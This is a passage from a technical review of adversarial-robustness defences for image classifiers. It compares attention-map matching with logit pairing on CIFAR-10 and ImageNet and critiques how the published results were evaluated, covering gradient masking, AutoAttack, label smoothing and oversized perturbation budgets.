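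The weights are a bigger problem, because Suzuki and colleagues took those for logits and maps from earlier work, where they had been chosen for differently constructed losses. The logit weight came from Cui and colleagues, who used squared differences between logits, which can be large. The map weight came from Wang and colleagues, who added up absolute differences between maps without normalising them. The appendix to the ARREST paper uses the same distance $d$ for all three targets. If this is the distance defined above, the map term can add at most 2 to the loss and the logit term at most 1, but the full-tensor term can add up to 50.

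Suzuki and colleagues think maps and logits did worse because they constrain the network less than the full tensor does. This is plausible. In the earlier example where a perturbation swaps the contents of two channels, the distance between the maps is 0, while the distance between the full tensors is 1, the largest possible. But weights that were too small would produce the same ranking, and we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

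Starting the student as a copy of the teacher may also have left little for the map loss to change. Even after fine-tuning without any constraint, the student's activations on clean images had a cosine similarity of 0.753 with the teacher's. Matching could matter more in a network that doesn't start as a copy.

Goodman and colleagues compared matching maps with matching logits in the journal version of their paper, and matching maps did better. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each penalty separately, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

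| Training | Clean | FGSM | Seven-step PGD | AutoAttack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.2 | 55.7 | 51.6 | 46.1 | 57.3 |
| Logit pairing | 82.7 | 56.4 | 52.7 | 46.8 | 59.4 |
| Map matching | 83.5 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 48.4 | 59.2 |
| TRADES | 82.1 | 58.1 | 54.6 | 49.0 | 58.9 |

Map matching beat logit pairing by 1.6 points under AutoAttack and by 0.8 points on clean images. Its lead was only 0.3 points under seven-step PGD, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so the advantage doesn't come from testing with a weak attack.

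Another check is the RayS attack, which uses only the network's predicted label and so isn't hindered by useless gradients. If a defence had merely masked its gradients, RayS could find many adversarial examples that PGD missed. But all four networks were more accurate under RayS than under PGD.

Like logit pairing, TRADES constrains only the outputs. It was 0.6 points more robust than map matching under AutoAttack, though 1.4 points less accurate on clean images. TRADES differs from logit pairing in both its penalty and its training attack, and either difference could explain why it was more robust than logit pairing. Map matching therefore did better than logit pairing, but not clearly better than TRADES.

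It's hard to say why maps and logits rank differently in the two experiments. Goodman and colleagues matched maps at several layers, used a smaller network and took the target from the network itself, while Suzuki and colleagues matched one layer to a frozen teacher. Goodman and colleagues don't report the weights of their losses or the spread between runs. Their logit pairing gained only 0.7 points over adversarial training under AutoAttack, and a different weight might have narrowed its gap to map matching. Until someone tunes both weights with equal care, a difference of one or two points is weak evidence of which target is better.

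### Maps in addition to logits

Wu and colleagues added their defence to both plain adversarial training and logit pairing, so their results show whether matching maps helps when logits are already matched. They tested a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 16/255, and a small convolutional network on handwritten digits with 0.3. Besides PGD, they used CW, Carlini and Wagner's attack, which compares the correct class's logit with the highest logit among the wrong classes instead of using the cross-entropy loss. Both attacks took 100 steps, and the figures are in per cent.

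| Data | Training | Clean | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 83.36 | 44.72 | 35.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training and their defence | 83.62 | 48.49 | 39.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit pairing | 82.80 | 48.60 | 40.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit pairing and their defence | 80.50 | 51.99 | 42.34 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training | 55.37 | 0.0 | 0.28 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training and their defence | 46.48 | 1.3 | 18.05 |
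| ImageNet | Logit pairing | 50.68 | 9.94 | 3.93 |
| ImageNet | Logit pairing and their defence | 47.06 | 12.59 | 31.37 |
| Digits | Adversarial training | 99.00 | 92.49 | 85.17 |
| Digits | Adversarial training and their defence | 99.20 | 93.02 | 89.77 |
| Digits | Logit pairing | 98.61 | 94.68 | 92.39 |
| Digits | Logit pairing and their defence | 98.52 | 94.82 | 92.72 |

On CIFAR-10, adding logit pairing alone to adversarial training gained 3.88 points under PGD, and adding the defence alone gained 3.77. Adding both gained 7.27, almost the sum of the two. If both losses corrected the same errors, the second should have added much less. This is some of the best evidence that a map-based defence can add robustness that logit pairing doesn't.

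The defence also includes the rectification loss, which doesn't compare maps. Wu and colleagues varied the weight of each loss with the other fixed and found that accuracy was generally best with both weights at 0.01. They concluded that both losses matter, but they give no result for logit pairing and map matching without the rectification loss, so we can't tell how much of the extra 3.39 points under PGD, or of the 2.34 under CW, came from matching the maps.

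The combination also lowered clean accuracy, from 82.80% to 80.50%. A network can often trade clean accuracy for robustness without using maps, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues did by raising the weight in TRADES. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) finds that logit pairing also makes networks more robust but noticeably less accurate on clean images. The paper suggests that forcing the logits of clean and adversarial images to be close is unreasonable because the images follow different distributions. A better control for Wu and colleagues' experiment would strengthen logit pairing until clean accuracy also fell to 80.5%, then compare robustness. However, when they added the defence to plain adversarial training, robustness rose with no loss of clean accuracy, so this trade-off can't explain all their results.

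The gain also depends on the number of attack steps. Adding the defence to logit pairing on CIFAR-10 gained only 0.64 points under ten steps of PGD, from 52.79% to 53.43%. The gain was 3.30 points at 20 steps and stayed about the same up to 100.

On ImageNet, accuracy under CW rose 27 points with the defence, from 3.93% to 31.37%, but this overstates the gain in robustness. The defended network was only 12.59% accurate under PGD, so its robust accuracy can't be higher than that. If we take the stronger of the two attacks for each network, the upper limit on robust accuracy rises by less than nine points, from 3.93% to 12.59%.

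On ImageNet, the network with logit pairing scored 9.94% under FGSM's single step but 23.67% under ten steps of PGD, which is odd because more steps should make an attack stronger. With the defence added, accuracy under PGD fell from 29.15% at ten steps to 12.59% at 100, and a longer attack might have lowered it further. The defence also lowered clean accuracy by 3.62 points.

On handwritten digits, the defence added almost no robustness to logit pairing. This may be because logit pairing had already removed most of the errors that the defence could correct. In that case, matching maps and matching logits largely correct the same errors on this easy task. Wu and colleagues instead suggest that there is little attention to correct, because a digit sits in the centre and fills much of the picture. That explanation fits less well with the results for plain adversarial training, where adding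 the defence raised accuracy under the CW attack by 4.60 points on digits, compared with 3.85 points on CIFAR-10.

Goodman and colleagues did combine map matching and logit pairing without any third loss, but only in tests with transfer attacks. They built adversarial examples with 200 steps of PGD against an undefended ResNet-101 and tried them on defended versions of the same architecture. These are the accuracies in per cent with a budget of 0.5:

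| Data | Adversarial training | Logit pairing | Map matching | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, 17 classes | 34 | 23 | 24 | 50 |
| ImageNet, 4 classes | 76 | 54 | 76 | 82 |
| Dogs and cats | 51 | 56 | 50 | 67 |

The combination did best on all three datasets, by a wide margin on two. But an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and then no network could do better than guessing. With 17 equally common types of flower, guessing would give about 6%, so a score of 50% mainly shows that the attack was weak.

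The datasets are also small or uninformative. The ImageNet subset has 200 test images, so the six-point lead comes to 12 images. On dogs and cats, guessing would give 50%, so adversarial training and map matching seem to have had no useful robustness to this attack. On the flowers, each loss alone was worse than plain adversarial training, yet both together were much better, and Goodman and colleagues don't explain why. Their white-box test with AutoAttack would have been a far better test of the combination, but it includes map matching only on its own.

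Two experiments from 2026 isolate the effect of matching attention maps in transformers, though both use self-attention maps and neither uses adversarial attacks. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* compares combinations of three distillation targets, which are whole-image features, patch features and attention maps. Students that matched all three were the most accurate on images with missing patches or added noise.

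Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, instead changed the attention that students had copied from a teacher. A penalty that made different parts of the image attend to less similar places had no detectable effect on accuracy with sketches and other unfamiliar kinds of picture, even though a map term can accompany better results in another setting.

### Using maps to correct the logits

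Matching outputs can also fail if the target is poor, and maps may help improve the target. Some defences take the target from an inverse adversarial example, an image with a small perturbation that lowers the loss instead of raising it. The network is more confident about this image than about the clean one, and more often right. UIAT, one of these defences, trains the network to give adversarial examples output probabilities similar to those it gives inverse ones.

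Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, found that the extra confidence may come partly from the background. When they strengthened the inverse perturbation, the Grad-CAM maps of a UIAT network spread into the background more than those of a network with plain adversarial training. A network trained on such targets could learn to recognise a sheep by the grass around it. However, they defined the background as the region where the class activation is low, so more overlap with it shows that the map has spread beyond its usual area, but not necessarily onto the scenery.

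They also found signs of overfitting. Raising the budget of the inverse perturbation from 4/255 to 12/255 increased UIAT's accuracy under AutoAttack on the training images from 61.45% to 65.28%, but lowered it on the test images from 52.07% to 50.85%. We would expect this if the network had learned backgrounds that don't carry over to new pictures, although overfitting can have other causes.

Their defence, debiased high-confidence adversarial training, uses a map to estimate how much the background contributes to the target. It computes a Grad-CAM map of the clean image and blanks out the parts of the inverse example where the map is strong. The network then classifies what remains. With $\check z$ for the logits of the whole inverse example and $\check z_B$ for those of its background, the corrected target is

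$$\check z^{*}=\check z-\check z_B$$

and the training loss includes the KL divergence between the probabilities from $\check z^{*}$ and those of the adversarial example. Suppose the inverse example has a logit of 5 for "sheep" and 1 for "cow", while its background alone has logits of 3 and 0. The corrected logits are 2 and 1, so the target probability for "sheep" falls from 98% to 73%. The adversarial example no longer has to match confidence that comes from the grass.

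A second loss rewards the network for enlarging the part of $\check z$ that is perpendicular to $\check z_B$, so that the background accounts for a smaller share of the logits. The network could partly reduce this loss by scaling up all its logits, which would not change its decisions. On a small network, the corrected target alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.35% to 49.47%, the second loss alone to 49.73%, and both together to 50.25%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 78.03% to 79.28%.

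The same group later concluded that subtracting the whole background removes too much. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the backgrounds from 50 images in each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell sharply for some classes but hardly changed or rose for others. They therefore subtract only a fraction of $\check z_B$, and a small separate network predicts that fraction for each image. The table compares both versions with UIAT on WRN-28-10, another wide residual network. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

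| Data and budget | UIAT | Full subtraction | Adaptive subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 82.94 / 52.17 | 83.95 / 53.10 | 85.92 / 54.56 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 57.65 / 29.03 | 59.14 / 30.17 | 62.38 / 31.24 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.64 / 40.18 | 65.90 / 41.70 | 67.12 / 42.85 |

Both versions improved both clean and robust accuracy. With a fixed fraction of one half, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.99%, about the same as with full subtraction, so the further improvement seems to depend on choosing the fraction for each image.

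It is unclear how well that choice works. To train the small network, Luo and colleagues hide the object and measure how a classifier's confidence in the correct class changes. If confidence falls, they treat the background as helpful, but a fall shows only that the object matters, which should be true of most images. Their ResNet-18 results are also identical to those in the earlier paper's test of both losses (79.28% on clean images, 57.21% under ten steps of PGD and 50.25% under AutoAttack). This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it makes the size of the improvement uncertain.

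None of these losses matches maps. They use a map only to decide which pixels count as background, and it doesn't have to be an attention map. When Luo and colleagues replaced Grad-CAM with SAM, a model that outlines objects regardless of what the classifier responds to, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 54.56% to 56.10%. The object's location seems to be the useful information, and the classifier's own map is only a rough substitute for it. Zhang, Weng and colleagues found the bias when using inverse examples, so their results don't show that it also affects ordinary logit pairing, which takes its target from the clean image.

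### The gains side by side

None of these experiments adds only map matching to logit pairing and tests the result with a strong white-box attack. Matching maps gave higher accuracy than matching logits in one of the two AutoAttack comparisons and lower accuracy in the other. The larger gains come from experiments that used weaker attacks or added other loss terms. The table shows the map-based method's accuracy minus the alternative's, in percentage points.

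| Comparison | Model and data | Attack | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Main confounders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps instead of logits, Suzuki and colleagues | WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | −0.57 | +0.25 | Weights from other papers; no repeated runs |
| Maps instead of logits, Goodman and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | +1.6 | +0.8 | Weights not given |
| Maps instead of TRADES, Goodman and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | −0.6 | +1.4 | Different attack during training |
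| Maps added to logits, Goodman and colleagues | ResNet-101, flowers | Transferred PGD, 200 steps | +27 | Not given | Weak attack; unrealistic budget |
| Defence added to logit pairing, Wu and colleagues | Small residual network, CIFAR-10 | PGD / CW, 100 steps | +3.39 / +2.34 | −2.30 | Rectification loss; lower clean accuracy |
| Defence added to logit pairing, Wu and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | PGD / CW, 100 steps | +2.65 / +27.44 | −3.62 | As above; inconsistent attack results |
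| Defence added to logit pairing, Wu and colleagues | Small convolutional network, digits | PGD / CW, 100 steps | +0.14 / +0.33 | −0.09 | Rectification loss |
| Full background subtraction instead of UIAT, Zhang, Weng and colleagues | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | +0.93 | +1.01 | No map matching; second loss |
| Adaptive subtraction instead of UIAT, Luo and colleagues | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | +2.39 | +2.98 | No map matching; second loss; extra network |

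## How much of the reported robustness survives stronger attacks?

Under AutoAttack, matching maps instead of outputs changed robust accuracy by less than two points in either direction. Some papers proposing these defences report much larger gains. AGKD-BML, the defence by Wang and colleagues, beats plain adversarial training by 25 points on CIFAR-10, and the defence by Li, Feng and colleagues beats logit pairing by more than 17. Both gains come from tests with PGD-20. High accuracy under PGD can mean that few adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget, or that PGD failed to find them.

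### Gradient masking and its warning signs

PGD follows the gradient to find adversarial examples, so it can miss them when the gradient is close to zero, is random, or points towards a small bump in the loss near the image. This problem is called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some of the seven used operations with no useful derivative, some added randomness, and some ran such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

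Athalye and colleagues got around each problem by replacing non-differentiable operations with smooth approximations when computing gradients, averaging gradients over many random draws, or searching over different variables. Their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not rely on gradient masking and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

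A network trained with map matching can learn to mask its gradients, even though it has no random or non-differentiable parts that would mask them by design. The map penalty covers only the perturbations that the training attack finds, so the network can lower the penalty in two ways. It can respond to those perturbed images as it does to clean ones, or it can distort the loss surface until the attack finds only harmless perturbations. The maps match during training in both cases, but in the second the adversarial examples still exist.

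Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger perturbation budget does not make attacks more successful.

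None of these signs should appear if the attacks work properly. A white-box attacker, for example, can do everything a black-box attacker can. But a defence can mask its gradients without showing any of the signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studied a defence that adds learned amounts of random noise to a network's weights and that had passed all five checks. On 100 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 4/255, the noise raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 random draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise.

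### The collapse of logit pairing on ImageNet

Kannan and colleagues measured logit pairing's 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against targeted attacks, which try to produce one particular wrong class, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested their released network in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

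Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from other, unreleased networks. The 0.6% therefore applies only to the released network and does not disprove the published 27.9%. The released network was also trained to classify only clean images, and perturbed images entered its training only through the pairing penalty. The map-matching defences described earlier train on the correct labels of perturbed images, which should make them harder to break.

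Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface lower and bumpier. PGD then needed more steps to find an adversarial example, but it still found one.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* extends this test to other networks and datasets. The table shows percentage accuracy under three versions of PGD. The longer attack uses larger steps, and the last column repeats it from many random starting points (10,000 for handwritten digits and 100 for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet). The perturbation budget is 0.3 for the digits and 16/255 for Tiny ImageNet.

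| Data | Training | Default PGD | Longer PGD | Longer PGD with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pairing unrelated clean images | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Digits | Penalty on large logits | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Digits | Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Released logit pairing network | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial training | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
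| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial training and logit pairing | 25.4 | 19.6 | 16.5 |

The first two rows explain Kannan and colleagues' odd control experiment, in which matching the logits of unrelated digits seemed to make a network robust. Almost none of that robustness was real. On Tiny ImageNet, the released logit pairing network beat adversarial training under default PGD but lost to it by nearly 13 points under the strongest attack.

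For networks trained only on perturbed images, adding logit pairing gained just 0.2 points on Tiny ImageNet and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. The gains were larger for networks trained on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed images, whose accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 9.4% to 13.5% on Tiny ImageNet and from 7.3% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10. Even these gains could come from a distorted loss surface, according to the paper.

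The paper also tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs on randomly shifted images instead of using backpropagation. SPSA reduced the accuracy of the digit network with the penalty on large logits to 54.1%. This was lower than its accuracy under default PGD, which is one of the warning signs, but PGD with restarts reduced it much further, to 5.0%. An attack that doesn't use backpropagation can therefore reveal a problem but greatly underestimate it.

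### AGKD-BML under PGD and AutoAttack

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of AGKD-BML on seven attack steps instead of the usual two. The table compares the accuracy of both versions, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Feature scattering is a defence that builds its training attacks from the network's features and uses no attention maps.

| Training | Attack steps in training | Clean | PGD-20 | CW, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
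|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 7 | 86.19 | 45.57 | 46.26 | 44.04 |
| Feature scattering | 1 | 90.0 | 70.5 | 62.4 | 36.64 |
| AGKD-BML | 2 | 91.99 | 71.02 | 63.67 | 37.07 |
| AGKD-BML | 7 | 86.25 | 57.30 | 53.36 | 50.59 |

The two-step version is 25 points more accurate than adversarial training under PGD-20 but seven points less accurate under AutoAttack. Running PGD for longer would not have shown this, because 100 steps lowered accuracy only to 70.72%. PGD had stopped improving, but it had missed adversarial examples for about a third of the test images.

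The seven-step version holds up much better. It loses 6.7 points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack but still beats adversarial training by 6.5 points. This is the best AutoAttack result on CIFAR-10 among the map-matching defences discussed so far, but matching the maps may not be the reason. Training also included the triplet loss and stopped five passes through the training data after the learning rate first dropped, when robustness is often highest. For the versions trained on many attack steps, Wang and colleagues also used MART, a loss that gives extra weight to misclassified images. The 44.04% for adversarial training is Croce and Hein's measurement of Mądry and colleagues' network, which had none of these additions.

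MART combined with channel-wise activation suppressing is a closer comparison, because it also changes how a network uses its features. Trained on ten-step attacks, it reached 48.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, 2.1 points below AGKD-BML trained on seven-step attacks. With ten steps, AGKD-BML reached 50.80%, and a larger network raised this to 51.63%.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, so this is the relevant figure for comparisons with other work. AGKD-BML's 50.59% is well within the 27–64% range of the robust CIFAR-10 models in VanillaBench but far from the top.

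Wang and colleagues tested the separate components only against the weaker attacks. Under PGD-20, accuracy was 45.57% for adversarial training, 60.51% with the triplet loss alone, 65.93% with map matching alone and 71.02% with both. Map matching alone thus appears to add 20 points. But the complete two-step network loses 34 points under AutoAttack, so most of this gain could disappear too. The comparison also lacks a network trained with the same two-step attack and other settings but without either loss. Such a network might have scored well, since feature scattering reached 70.5% without any maps.

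### Label smoothing

AGKD-BML uses label smoothing of 0.5, a setting Wang and colleagues copied from feature scattering. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class below 1 and gives the rest to the wrong classes. In a common version with ten classes, a setting of 0.5 gives the correct class a target of 0.5 and each wrong class about 0.056. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by $\ln 9\approx 2.2$, and a larger lead increases the loss.

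This could make PGD less effective. The gradient that it follows is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{c\ne y}p_c\,\nabla_x(z_c-z_y)$$

where each term points in the direction that helps wrong class $c$ overtake the correct class $y$. If one wrong class has most of the remaining probability, PGD heads towards it. If all nine have about the same probability, PGD follows an average of nine directions, which can partly cancel. AutoAttack includes a targeted attack that tries the wrong classes one at a time, so it avoids this problem.

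The results with CW fit this explanation. CW pushes inputs toward only the strongest wrong class, and it lowered the two-step network's accuracy to 63.67%, more than seven points lower than PGD-20 did. Against plain adversarial training, however, CW was slightly weaker than PGD. Label smoothing also resembles the penalty on large logits, since both discourage a network from giving the correct class a large lead. That penalty made a digit classifier look robust when it wasn't.

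But label smoothing can't explain the whole gap between PGD and AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues describe it as part of their general training setup, yet the gap is much smaller for the seven-step version. The two-step version's weaker training attack probably contributes too. Retraining the two-step network without smoothing, and then with smoothing but without attention-map matching, would separate these causes.

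### Wang and colleagues' defence of their results

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to AutoAttack's combination of four kinds of attack, which means a network must resist a wider variety of examples. They argue that training with seven steps produces more varied examples than training with two, and that it gives up some accuracy under the usual attacks to gain robustness under AutoAttack. They still consider the two-step version useful when the defender knows which attacks to expect.

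The explanation may be correct as an account of training, but AutoAttack has the same perturbation budget and threat model as PGD, and all four of its attacks search the same set of images. If any of them succeeds, an adversarial example exists within 8/255, and an attacker is free to find it by a method other than PGD. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) rejects testing a defence against an attacker who is unaware of it, and relying on resistance to familiar attacks alone is a similar mistake.

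Wang and colleagues also give four reasons why their network does not mask its gradients:

- PGD is stronger than FGSM, which left 76.69% accuracy.
- Accuracy falls steadily as they increase the number of attack steps or the budget.
- Adversarial examples from an undefended network are much weaker than white-box attacks and leave 90.75% accuracy.
- A gradient-free attack leaves 88.67%.

The checks show that several of the warning signs are absent, but the noise defence that Popovic and colleagues broke had passed all five. The gradient-free result reflects the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the network, because AutoAttack found adversarial examples for over half of the test images that the gradient-free attack had left correctly classified.

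Wang and colleagues could still be right about the gradients. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients, but with different losses or search methods from PGD's. If those three caused most of the additional errors, the gradients were useful and PGD used them badly. A breakdown by attack would settle this, but the paper reports only the combined score. Whether or not this is gradient masking, the 71.02% greatly overstates the two-step network's robustness.

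### A flat loss surface as evidence

Li, Feng and colleagues report 91.89% clean accuracy and 63.81% under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.52% and 46.28% for logit pairing. They give no AutoAttack result and leave gradient-free attacks to future work. A score of 63.81% under AutoAttack would put their network near the top of the range in VanillaBench, which would be surprising for seven-step adversarial training with a map penalty and logit pairing. Two-step AGKD-BML had almost the same clean accuracy and a higher score under PGD-20, but its accuracy fell to 37.07% under AutoAttack.

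Their accuracies at different numbers of attack steps are another reason for caution. The shorter PGD attack uses seven steps on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100.

| Data | Training | FGSM | Shorter PGD | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 56.22 | 49.70 | 45.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit pairing | 60.57 | 52.32 | 46.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Li, Feng and colleagues | 76.74 | 70.15 | 63.81 |
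| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 29.24 | 24.82 | 24.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit pairing | 31.83 | 27.50 | 26.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | Li, Feng and colleagues | 62.65 | 35.03 | 28.72 |

Raising PGD from ten steps to 20 on CIFAR-100 lowers the accuracy of Li, Feng and colleagues' network by 6.3 points, compared with less than one point for each of the other two networks. After ten steps, the attack had nearly converged against those two but not against theirs. Their lead over logit pairing shrinks from 31 points under FGSM to 2.1 under PGD-20, and a longer attack could remove the rest. On CIFAR-10, they plot accuracy for up to 100 steps and say that it declines more slowly than with adversarial training. But the accuracy of two-step AGKD-BML also held steady up to 100 steps.

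Li, Feng and colleagues argue that their network is robust because its loss surface is flat. They chose two CIFAR-10 test images and plotted the loss as each image moved in the direction of the attack and in a random direction. The surface was bumpy for an undefended network and much lower and flatter for theirs. They conclude that gradient masking can't explain their results, because it doesn't occur on a flat surface.

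A flat surface is also a common result of masking, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Scaling up all the logits, as in Croce and Hein's example, makes the loss almost zero around every image that the network classifies by a clear margin. The plot would look flat, and PGD would have no gradient to follow. Bumps are not a reliable sign either, since PGD reduced the undefended network to 0% accuracy in seven steps despite its bumpy surface.

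The plots also cover only two directions out of 3,072, for two images. An adversarial example could lie in any of the other directions. Engstrom and colleagues used similar plots more convincingly. They had already found the adversarial examples and used the plots to explain why PGD needed more steps.

It is just as uncertain how much of the 17-point lead over logit pairing comes from the maps. Li, Feng and colleagues trained versions with the map loss alone and with logit pairing alone, but they compare them only by showing attention maps for an example image, without giving accuracies. All the defended versions' maps cover the object better than the undefended network's, and the complete version's map covers it best. The team has released its code and models, so anyone could run AutoAttack on them.

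### A familiar attack and an enormous budget

Testing a network with the same attack used in training can greatly overstate its robustness. In the 2018 version of Wu and colleagues' paper, the CIFAR-10 network that scored 0.36% under PGD-20 scored 76.59% under one step of its training attack, about four points below its clean accuracy. Five steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 7.93%.

Accuracy was far lower under PGD than under the one-step attack, even though PGD had the smaller budget (0.1 against 0.15). Every image that PGD could reach was also within the larger budget, so the network's true robust accuracy at 0.15 was at most 0.36%, and the one-step attack overstated it by at least 76 points. Plain adversarial training on the same kind of attack did no better, with 66.29% accuracy under the one-step attack and 0.02% under PGD-20. The later version of the defence trains on PGD, so this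 failure doesn't apply to the results in the previous section.

Goodman and colleagues tested their combination of attention-map matching and logit pairing on flower photographs, with perturbation budgets of 0.25 and 0.5. At 0.25, accuracy was 68% against attacks built on a ResNet-101 and 70% against attacks built on a ResNet-152. At 0.5, the corresponding figures were 50% and 51%. The abstract lists 50% and 51% next to both budgets, but in the results they apply only to 0.5.

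Carlini and colleagues point out that with pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 allows the perturbation $\delta=0.5-x$, which turns any photograph uniformly grey. True robust accuracy at this budget therefore can't exceed the 6% expected from guessing, so the reported 50% is at least 44 points too high. The smaller budget of 0.25 is still eight times the usual 8/255. Carlini and colleagues note that even noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

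The attacks fell far short of these limits because they were transfer attacks, which don't use the defended network's parameters or gradients. On Goodman and colleagues' four ImageNet classes, even an undefended ResNet-101 kept about 50% accuracy, twice the rate of guessing, against adversarial examples generated using the ResNet-152.

Their results also show the fifth warning sign. On those four classes, the combined defence scored 82% at both budgets, so doubling the allowed change made no difference. With a step size of 1/256, the ten-step version of their attack could change a pixel by at most 0.04, however large the budget. Two hundred steps could reach the limit only if a pixel kept moving mostly in the same direction.

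With the budget of 0.25, map matching alone scored 41% on the flowers, logit pairing scored 47%, and plain adversarial training scored 55%. So the large gain again comes only from the combination.

### What a sound evaluation would include

Carlini and colleagues recommend that researchers design attacks for the particular defence and try as hard as they can to break it. These adaptive attacks assume that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works. Standard attacks with default settings are only a starting point, because their designers tuned them against older defences.

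After training, a network defended by map matching doesn't compute or compare attention maps, so an attack can ignore the maps and target the logits directly. To avoid the averaging problem with PGD's usual loss, the attack can try to raise the logit of one wrong class at a time above that of the correct class.

Training penalises the network when a perturbation changes its attention map, so an attacker could also search for perturbations that cause errors without changing the map. An attack could raise a wrong class's logit while penalising changes to the attention map, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues did with explanation maps on undefended networks. A perfect unrestricted attack would find any adversarial example that this one could. But real attacks are imperfect, and the penalty could lead them to examples that the training attack never reached. Finding many of these would mean that the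 network had learned to keep its map stable under perturbation but not its predictions.

An attack's settings need as much care as its loss. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, which they expect within 100 to 1,000 steps for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and using at least ten random starting points. Some attacks on logit pairing needed more than that. For one of the networks trained to match the logits of unrelated digits, only a few of 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example for some images.

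An evaluation should also include attacks that fail for different reasons. Carlini and colleagues suggest one attack that uses only output scores, another that uses only the predicted label, and transfer attacks from both an undefended and an adversarially trained network. An image should count as safe only if every attack fails on it. They also recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget until accuracy falls to chance, which would have made the problem with the flower results obvious.

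None of these tests shows whether matching the maps improves robustness. That requires a comparison network trained with the same attack, label smoothing, learning-rate schedule and extra losses, but without the map penalty. Carlini and colleagues similarly advise removing the parts of a method meant to provide robustness and attacking what remains. If that version also appears robust under PGD, the attack is probably flawed.

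## Would another internal signal be better to match?

An attention map records where a layer responds but not which channels respond, information that the final classifier depends on in many networks. In ARREST, matching the full activation tensor gave higher robust accuracy than matching the map, although the weights of the losses may explain the difference. The table compares several other possible signals for a CIFAR-10 network whose last convolutional layer has 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid.

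| Signal | Numbers per image | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | 64 | Which channel responded |
| Channel averages | 64 | Where each channel responded |
| CAM of one class | 64 | Evidence for the other classes |
| Gradient of the loss with respect to the input | 3,072 | How each class's score changes separately |
| Full activation tensor | 4,096 | Nothing from this layer |

Channel averages are as compact as an attention map and, in a network with the simple ending that CAM requires, they determine the label. But logits also determine the label, and logit pairing matches only ten numbers. Waseda and colleagues made the channel averages almost identical for clean and perturbed images and got only mediocre robustness. The gradient is the only signal in the table that describes how the network behaves on images close to the one it is processing.

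### Input gradients

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained students to match a teacher's input gradients as well as its outputs. Leaving out the temperature, the student minimises

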